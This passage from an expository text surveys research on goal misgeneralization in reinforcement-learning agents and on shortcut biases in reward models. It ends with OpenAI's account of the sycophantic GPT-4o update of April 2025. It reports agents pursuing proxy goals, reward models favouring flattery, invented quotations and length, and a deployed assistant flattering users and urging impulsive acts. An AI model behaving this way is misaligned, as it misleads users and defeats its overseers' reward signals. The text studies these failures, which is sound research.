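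These results apply only partly to human values. They show that networks can ignore a useful feature they are able to learn, so we can't assume that a reward model has learned everything its labels contain. But they don't show how often real preference data contain a shortcut as easy to learn as a digit placed above a photograph, because the researchers chose how easy to make the shortcut. Most of the networks also started from random weights, whereas a reward model usually starts from a language model, whose earlier training may have made some complicated hypotheses simpler for it. Earlier training doesn't guarantee that a network will avoid shortcuts, since Hermann and colleagues found that networks already trained on a large image collection still relied too much on backgrounds.

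The controls are also harder to reproduce for human values. An experimenter can pad responses to test whether a reward model depends on length, but can't shuffle kindness or good sense among responses, because these aren't separate parts of the input. The experimenter also can't remove every simple sign of a good answer to see whether the network learns what else makes an answer good.

One of Hermann and colleagues' experiments used a label that records a human judgement. They trained networks to predict whether photographs of celebrities were labelled "attractive", and varied how often the attractive faces in the training set were also smiling. As smiling became a better predictor, the networks did much worse on faces where smiling and the label disagreed, and the drop was larger than for an ideal statistical classifier. Hermann and colleagues therefore count smiling as a non-core feature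 that the networks overuse. This is less clear-cut than with cows and grass, where everyone agrees that the cow is the core feature. People may well find a face more attractive because it is smiling, and to that extent a network that uses the smile has learned part of the judgement. How much the smile should count depends on what the annotators meant by "attractive", which can't be determined by manipulating the images.

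## Experiments with agents that learn the wrong goal

When an image classifier relies too heavily on smiles and gives a wrong label, the label does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent is a system that chooses one action after another, so it acts on its own mistakes. If it has learned to pursue the wrong goal, everything else it has learned helps it reach that goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns low reward because it seems to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. In a failure of capability, the agent does nothing sensible. The neighbour who threw away the hospital letter had the wrong goal, whereas losing the key to the letterbox would have been a failure of capability.

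To make "seems to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. An agent has misgeneralized if its reward is low and the goal explanation makes its path more probable. They tested this definition on a small grid, using paths they had scripted. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. Because the paths were scripted, the test shows only that the definition separates clear cases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies how low a "low reward" is. The calculation also becomes unmanageable in large environments, so in the video games that follow,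 Langosco and colleagues inferred the agents' goals from their behaviour.

### Four games with something moved

The games came from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. An agent saw only the pixels on the screen and normally trained on 100,000 levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising a few routes.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

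The researchers then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the error, and higher percentages reduced it further. The result appears only as a graph, from which one early reader estimated that the error fell by a factor of about three. Even agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin in training picked it up slightly more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had learned a little about coins.

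The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall, even though both were trained on the same rewards. This suggests that training doesn't always find a single simplest goal, even within one agent.

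The next game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location until the region was "quite large", for which they give no exact cut-off. They were surprised that it used location for so long, because going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward even in training. Shah and colleagues' networks likewise kept using an imperfect feature. Other researchers found that a mouse trained with a five-by-five region did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner.

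In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, since "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training rewards equally well.

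In the last game, opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

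*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a similar confusion in the reward function itself, and proves that valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can lead to severe misalignment. This can happen when an agent can't often visit high-reward states but can often visit states that are useful mainly as steps towards something else. Keys roughly fit that description. In the game, however, the reward function was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

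Other kinds of learning can fail in the same way. *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* describes how the language model Gopher learned to evaluate expressions from a few examples and then asked the user redundant questions. It also argues that continual training wouldn't remove the problem, because whenever a system acts, the present situation tests what it learned from past experience.

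### Simpler, more frequent or just more visible

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxy goals that are easier to learn than the intended one. A proxy might use simpler features or have a denser reward, meaning one that arrives more often. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't measure how complex either goal is, and the two explanations often predict the same proxy. In CoinRun, running right is a simple rule, and every step to the right also counts as progress. The corner maze is more informative, because in the original training the mouse reached the corner and the cheese at the same moment, so neither goal was rewarded more often. But reaching the corner of a random maze takes about as much route-planning as reaching the cheese, so the two goals may differ little in complexity.

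A better design would vary complexity and density independently. Researchers could measure a proxy's complexity by how many labelled screens a network needs to learn to recognise when the agent has achieved the proxy. They would build games with simple proxies and games with complex ones. In half of each, the agent would achieve the proxy many times on the way to the reward, and in the other half only once, at the end. If agents learned the simple proxies in both halves and the complex ones in neither, density could not explain the difference. The proxy and the intended goal would also have to be equally conspicuous on the screen. Nobody seems to have run this full experiment, but several studies cover parts of it.

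Colour is directly present in the pixels, while a network has to learn shapes, so the agent may have chosen the yellow gem because colour is the simpler, more conspicuous feature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze and found that the preference also depends partly on which colour channel an agent uses to find its goal. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the choice between them is arbitrary. When the researchers tested 100 agents on a yellow gem and a *green* line, many chose the line and others the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. An agent's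 choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that shrinking the image in the original game made lines invisible to the agent about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Agents still preferred the gem after they fixed this, so the difference in visibility can't fully explain the preference. But the 89% figure is weak evidence that agents find colour simpler than shape.

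Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The preferences were also surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the scores predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

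Some agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. So an agent's earlier training also affects what it seeks, which may not be the simplest goal that fits its latest training data. Each agent had only one random seed, which is a concern given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, though Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this.

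A side experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the separating design. A mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which in most training levels lies on a dish. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are equally simple and would be rewarded equally often. The network receives each level as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese, and the researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish. With one dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust when few levels separated the cheese from the dish, but with more, the mouse became much more likely to learn to go to the dish. The extra grids don't shorten the rule or make its reward more frequent, but they strengthen the dish's signal, in the sense of Hermann and colleagues' experiments. An agent can therefore learn the wrong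 goal even when that goal is neither simpler nor more often rewarded.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, supply the measurement of complexity that the 2022 experiments lacked. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is low when many nearby settings of a network's weights perform almost equally well, so that training needs little precision to find the solution. They used an open grid with the cheese in the top left corner in fewer than half of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agents learned in stages:

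| Stage | What the agent does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

By this measure, heading for the corner really is simpler than seeking the cheese. The theory behind it resembles Marty and colleagues' crossing lines. An idealised learner switches from a simple policy to a better one after $n^*$ episodes, where

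$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in complexity}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

If the complexities differ by 200 and the simpler policy loses an average of 0.01 reward per episode, the switch comes after about 250,000 episodes. If the episodes that reveal the simpler policy's mistake become ten times rarer, the average loss falls to 0.001 and the switch comes after about 3 million episodes.

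*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes another agent that moved from a simple goal to a more complex one. The agent first chopped down trees regardless of how many were left, and later only when more than six remained. This pattern seems to have held across 256 runs.

The agents learned simple policies first, which is consistent with simplicity being the cause but doesn't prove it. Elliott and colleagues didn't test whether agents learn cheese-seeking sooner when it is made simpler. Their coefficient also depends on the network's weights and not just its behaviour, since it fell late in training while the policy hardly changed. Nobody has worked out the exact relation between the idealised learner and ordinary training. Simplicity is still a good candidate explanation for the corner result, though it explains the gem and dish results poorly.

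### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The main proposal of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't require knowing why an agent prefers a proxy. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short on the true goal. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels, and their first theorem shows when this is risky. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is $\varepsilon$ or less, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere meets this stopping condition. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, failing on all of them lowers average reward by at most 0.01. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, so it needs no assumption about simplicity.

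The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of what the best policy could earn. A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to seek it. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, which proves the second theorem. The guarantee can weaken if parts of the level are hidden from the agent.

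The adversary needs to select mazes by regret rather than by low reward. When the researchers had it select for low reward, it chose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most settings, these mazes made up about 80% of its collection, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in both a corner maze and a version of keys and chests unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. With the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The published settings imply that a mouse in the corner maze trained on about 1.5 million levels, so at 1% it learned the wrong goal despite seeing some 15,000 distinguishing levels. The idealised learner of preference pairs needed only about 90 distinguishing labels to overcome a 500-bit gap. Part of the difference may be that a label gives the learner the right answer, while a mouse that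 walks past the cheese gets no reward and isn't shown what it missed.

All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also made edited copies of difficult levels. When the researchers gave it the exact regret, computed by solving each level, it was robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

Training on regret was less reliable when the adversary had to estimate the best possible score, as it does in practice. The researchers used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level as the estimate. In keys and chests, an agent seldom achieves a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimates were poor and the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. Some mice trained on regret still failed to find the cheese in certain positions. If the original mix contained no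 distinguishing levels, the methods worked only when the adversary's edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

The method also depends on the reward being right in the levels the adversary finds. A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, wherever the cheese is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in precisely these unusual cases. To use the method for human values, someone would have to reliably judge every strange case the adversary found.

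## Studies of models fitted to human judgements and preferences

### Moral dilemmas in 22 numbers

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which participants decided whom a driverless car should kill. Each dilemma combined characters of twenty types, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and the participant chose whether the car should stay in its lane or swerve. The experiment collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tried to use a short formula to predict the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

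In the formula, each type of character has a fixed value, and a group is worth the sum of its members' values. A group loses points if the car would have to swerve to save it, and also if its members are crossing illegally. The two groups' totals then predict the choice as two scores do in the Bradley-Terry formula. The hypothesis consists of 22 numbers, 20 for the characters and 2 for the penalties.

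Agrawal and colleagues compared the formula with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters. The network received the same information but could combine it in any way, for example by valuing a girl differently depending on who stood on the other side. On small samples, the formula predicted well and the network predicted badly. More data hardly changed the formula's performance, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook it. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of crossover, and here it happened with human judgements instead of coloured digits.

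The network had the better AIC despite the penalty for its extra parameters. Those parameters add about 6,000 to its score, but with ten million decisions, a gain of only 0.0003 in the average log-probability offsets this. Agrawal and colleagues point out that with so much data, AIC is little more than a measure of fit.

The network predicted people's choices better than the formula did, which showed that the formula was missing something. The largest gaps between the formula's predictions and people's choices are an unreliable guide to what was missing, because among millions of dilemmas they are often due to chance. In the dilemma with the largest gap, more than 99% of 649 participants let the car hit a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to spare a dog and three cats. The formula strongly predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was close to the formula's, so this result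 was probably noise.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with the network instead of with the raw choices. A network trained on enough data averages out much of the noise, so its disagreements with the formula are more likely to reflect real patterns. The original formula gave a child the same value whoever was in the other group. Guided by the disagreements, the researchers added principles that also count differences between the two groups, for instance in age or sex, and these closed much of the gap between the formula and the network. They also found three subtler effects, which they called criminal dehumanisation, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in separate experiments.

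Judgements about these dilemmas are fairly compressible, though less so than the first formula assumed. This doesn't show how complex people's judgements are elsewhere. The test dilemmas had the same characters, car and crossing signals as the training dilemmas, so the improved formula passed only an in-distribution test. It has no term for promises or consent, because no dilemma varied them. The analysis also left out the Moral Machine dilemmas in which the car's passengers might die. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) had argued in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that standard experiments identify principles behind moral judgements but fail to generalise to situations where those principles conflict. The Moral Machine includes many such conflicts, but only among the considerations its designers included.

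A compact model can also fail because its form is wrong. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) simulated populations of Moral Machine participants and compared deep networks with a standard Bayesian model. When the Bayesian model's assumptions didn't match the population, the networks predicted the simulated decisions better.

### Exceptions learned by heart

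Reward models score free text, which can vary in far more ways than a street crossing. Their best-known shortcut is length. Longer answers often contain more information, so people have some reason to prefer them, but a reward model may still score them higher when the extra words add nothing.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what happens to the pairs that break such a rule in two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, who talked to 21 chatbots. The part of COMMUNITY they used has 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States, and a single model wrote all the responses.

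For each collection, the researchers fine-tuned the same small language model into a reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset. Each pair was left out of five of these runs. Each person's pairs were left out together, so that no reward model could learn someone's taste from her other answers.

For every pair, they then calculated the average probability that the reward models gave to the person's actual choice, both with and without training on that pair. The difference measures memorisation. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the reward models would have predicted the choice without training on the pair. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, the reward models memorised the choice. Most pairs were of the first kind.

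To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues used automated tools to label each response with 84 features, such as length in words and politeness. They added the collections' information about the people and chatbots. They then trained another small network to predict the two averages from these features, and used a standard method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In PRISM, the features explained 56% of the variation for seen pairs and 52% for unseen pairs. In COMMUNITY, they explained 63% for seen pairs and 38% for unseen pairs.

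The reward models tended to do well even on pairs they had not seen when the person had chosen the longer or more complex response, but they had to memorise pairs where she had chosen the shorter or simpler one. Similarly, they readily predicted choices of responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise choices of refusals. The researchers also used an algorithm to find distinguishing features automatically. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were ones where the person had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. The algorithm found no such clear division in COMMUNITY.

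The table gives the average size of each group's influence on the predictions.

| Group of features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | COMMUNITY, seen | COMMUNITY, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which chatbot wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |

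These figures are useful only for comparison, since an average of 0.83 is too large to be a change in probability. In both collections, length and complexity mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for seen ones. Compliance did too, but responses in COMMUNITY so rarely differed in compliance that Verhoeven and colleagues consider the compliance estimates for that collection unreliable.

Like the parents' message to their relative, the pattern is a short rule with a list of corrections. A new pair isn't on the list, so the rule applies. Shah and colleagues' networks likewise memorised the examples that the simple feature couldn't explain.

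It doesn't follow that the reward models relied on length too much. Memorising the answer to a pair leaves less for the pair's features to explain, so their influence would drop in almost any learner that memorises. Suppose people choose the longer response 65% of the time and nothing in the text reveals when they won't. Even the best possible predictor would then get the unseen exceptions wrong. Showing overreliance requires evidence that a better clue was available, or that the reward model gives length more weight than people do. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations, and say that causal claims would require intervening on the reward models' internal representations.

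The models may also have memorised more than they would in ordinary practice. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Each pair's unseen average is also noisy because it comes from only five runs. A smaller experiment with a model three times the size led to the same conclusions. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs.

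Some of the other patterns have little to do with simple rules. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which chatbot had written a response. The reward models ranked the chatbots much as the participants did, so this clue worked well within the collection, but it is of no use for a chatbot absent from the reward model's training data. In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models apparently memorised something specific to this group, much like the long rule that identified each contractor and adjusted to that contractor's taste.

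The reward models also raised their probabilities most on pairs where the person had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would generalise to obvious cases and memorise difficult ones. For PRISM, however, the training formula included the strength of preference, so the result partly follows from the formula.

Some exceptions in preference data are not worth learning. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even on these pairs, the model scored the rejected response higher 26% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the same pairs independently, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times.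 When two separately trained models disagree with an annotator, the label may well be wrong or ambiguous, though the models might also share a bias.

Revel and colleagues also found that training on one preference dataset weakened the influence of eloquence, a surface feature. An eloquent response scored 1.40 points higher than an otherwise similar one before training and 0.81 points higher afterwards. A harmless response went from scoring 0.85 points lower than a harmful one to scoring 2.09 points higher.

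### Changing one feature at a time

Changing one feature of a response and little else gives more direct evidence about what a reward model uses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. They then had the result rewritten to remove the feature, so that both versions contained the accidental changes that rewriting causes. Three people compared the versions, and the majority decided which was better.

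Four reward models trained on the same public preference data gave the higher score to the version with a list 89.5% of the time and to the longer version 60.1% of the time. Their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. For lists, the figure was only about 15% because people liked the lists too, so a strong preference for a surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake.

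Average preferences can mislead, as the results on sycophancy show. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but not in the same pairs, and they disagreed with people on roughly 40% of them. Three chatbots that the researchers used as judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

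Across the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers conclude that reward models amplify slight imbalances in their training data.

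That conclusion needs some care because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version scored higher and ignored by how much. Their "miscalibration rate" is therefore a rate of disagreement, and it can't distinguish a slight preference from a confident error. If a reward model learned exactly what the sample shows about jargon, it would give jargon an advantage of 0.18 points, which corresponds to a 54.4% probability of being preferred. On two versions that differ only in jargon, it would score the one with jargon higher every time, despite being only slightly more confident than chance.

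There is still a real disagreement, because people who compared versions of a response that differed mainly in jargon liked jargon less than the training labels would suggest. The researchers think this may be because features of ordinary responses occur together with other things people care about. For instance, if jargon often came with better answers in the training data, it would have helped predict which answers people preferred.

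The tests covered single questions in English, and the exaggerated versions may not resemble how these features normally vary. A reward model in use may still be given such exaggerated versions to score, since a language model trained on its scores can be rewarded for producing them.

### Five reward models and a reversed length bias

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models. The oldest was based on the language model DeBERTa. Of the four newer ones, three came from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models was then at the top of RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models.

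One test for length bias used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose a correct answer once it was padded.

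The developers of these newer models had chosen their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the reverse bias. If so, the data replaced one crude rule with another, since "shorter is better" takes no more bits to write down than "longer is better". But on the varied responses in RewardBench 2, scores from the leading Skywork model still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa, so the newer models don't penalise length everywhere. Some of this increase may be justified, because the longer responses could also be better.

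All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the high-confidence label would score highest on questions the model could answer, and the low-confidence label on the others.

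To test for sycophancy, they took only questions that the reward model answered correctly by itself and then had the user suggest an answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right | Correlation between preferred confidence label and being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
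| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | over 99% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

The Allen Institute's model almost always agreed with a user who was right, but it changed its correct answer more than half the time when the user was wrong. DeBERTa agreed with right and wrong users about equally often. It had answered all these questions correctly without a suggestion, so even correct suggestions lowered its accuracy.

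Moving the correct answer to a different position in a list also changed how often the reward models chose it, by between 2% and 28%. Fein and colleagues also tested whether scores depend on writing style. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more likely that model was than the others to have written a given response, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in either direction, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers did not rewrite the responses in another model's style, so this part of the audit is correlational.

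Fein and colleagues call length, expressed doubt and answer order low-complexity biases because a single direction in the network's internal activations accounts for much of each. They call sycophancy and style high-complexity because a single direction did not account for them in the same way. These labels describe how the network stores a feature. "Agree with the user" is about as short in English as "prefer the longer answer", yet it was entangled with useful signals inside these reward models. It is therefore risky to call a shortcut simple just because a person can state it briefly.

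### Looking for biases nobody suspected

The rewriting experiments and the audit covered only biases that the researchers chose in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search. One language model reads responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain high scores. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. The program keeps the features that raise the reward model's score but make a response worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then proposes and tests variations on these features.

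The researchers ran this search on the leading Skywork model for 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases, from seven of the topics, and 10 of these biases passed a final test on new questions. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search found it by accident, after a typing error in one of the original responses led the program to try misspellings, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

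A more worrying bias is the reward model's preference for answers with invented quotations from officials when the prompt asks about a plausible event that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details more broadly and found that they raised the score by 2.5 points on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means a probability of about 93% that the answer with invented details is preferred. The judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time, so the reward model's error is a confident one.

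Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model's preference for lists depended on the prompt. Adding a list changed the score by only 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.3 points when users asked for instructions for everyday tasks. A reward model that had learned "lists are good" would have favoured them in both cases. "Lists are good in instructions" is a longer rule and quite possibly a correct one, so reward models don't always learn the shortest rule available.

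A model's preference for triple spaces is a poor example of simplicity bias. The rule is short, but nobody has shown that the responses people chose contained more triple spaces than the ones they rejected, so it may not have helped the model predict any training label. The preference could be an accident of how the network handles unusual text.

The search depends heavily on its judge, since no human participants compared the responses. One confirmed bias was towards suggesting that believers in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic was causing them distress, which some people would consider good advice. The method can also miss rare features. When the researchers planted artificial biases, the first step found them most reliably if a good share of the sampled responses had the feature and a good share lacked it. They also caution that a language model trained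 on these scores might never produce some of the features the search found.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose features that a network might use as shortcuts, each written as a short line of code that is true or false of any text. Their main experiments used networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten features predicted the labels well in the training data. The researchers edited each feature out of the text while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the network's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. One feature multiplied the odds of one label by ten, yet neither network used it. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a particular network has learned it.

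Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 and found strong associations between its preference labels and features such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They didn't test any reward model on these features, so the result describes only the benchmark.

### What the different designs measure

The studies differ in how well they isolate a feature, whether they record how strongly a model prefers it, and how far the test cases are from the training data.

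| Study | Isolates a feature? | Measures confidence? | Tests unfamiliar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | By adding terms to a formula | Yes, through AIC | No |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | No, statistical association | Yes, as probabilities | New people from the same collections |
| Revel and colleagues | Mostly statistical association | Yes, as score differences | Rewritten responses |
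| Bharadwaj and colleagues | By rewriting | No | Exaggerated responses |
| Fein and colleagues | By rewriting, except for style | No, mainly how often it prefers a response | Edited benchmark answers |
| Wang and colleagues | By rewriting | Yes, as score differences | Edited responses to invented questions |

Rewriting answers is the best way to isolate a feature, but it never does so perfectly, because a padded answer is also more tedious and a vaguer one contains less information. Rewriting also creates an artificial shift in the cases. None of these experiments tested a reward model under a natural shift, for example by collecting new human judgements after a language model had trained on the reward model's scores. Verhoeven and colleagues' unseen pairs came from new people, but the topics, chatbots and collection methods stayed the same.

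None of the studies measured the description length of the competing rules. Agrawal and colleagues counted parameters, but a network with 3,000 parameters may compute something far simpler than one would expect from that number. Ravuru and Srivastava could have measured the length of their code but didn't, and nobody has written the corresponding code for what annotators want. The rule "prefer the longer answer" is short, but nobody knows how many more bits a pretrained language model would need for the annotators' other reasons.

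Marty and colleagues' method of estimating description lengths from learning curves could show whether models rely on length because it is simple to learn. Researchers would apply the method once to pairs of responses of equal length, where only the other reasons for a preference can predict the choice, and once to pairs where only length can. If length needed far fewer bits, and making the other reasons easier to learn reduced the reliance on length, that would be good evidence that simplicity was the cause. Researchers could select the examples from PRISM and COMMUNITY, which together contain almost 195,000 pairs.

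## Observations of deployed assistants

None of the reward-model studies observed a model in ordinary use. A deployed assistant answers real people, whose requests change without a researcher changing them, so its failures show whether the laboratory results matter in practice. These failures are much weaker evidence about causes, because companies rarely publish their training data, nobody trains a second assistant that differs only in its preference for simple rules, and no outsider can measure how many bits the assistant's network takes to encode a rule. A short rule would explain what users saw in each of the two cases below, but so would other things.

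### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

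OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

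Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. The company released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

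OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to the training, and it also used them among its measures in the A/B test. Such a test can show that a model has learned to earn approval, but not that the approval is deserved.

OpenAI first said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight and add a trial phase for volunteers.

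### A shortcut or a bad label?

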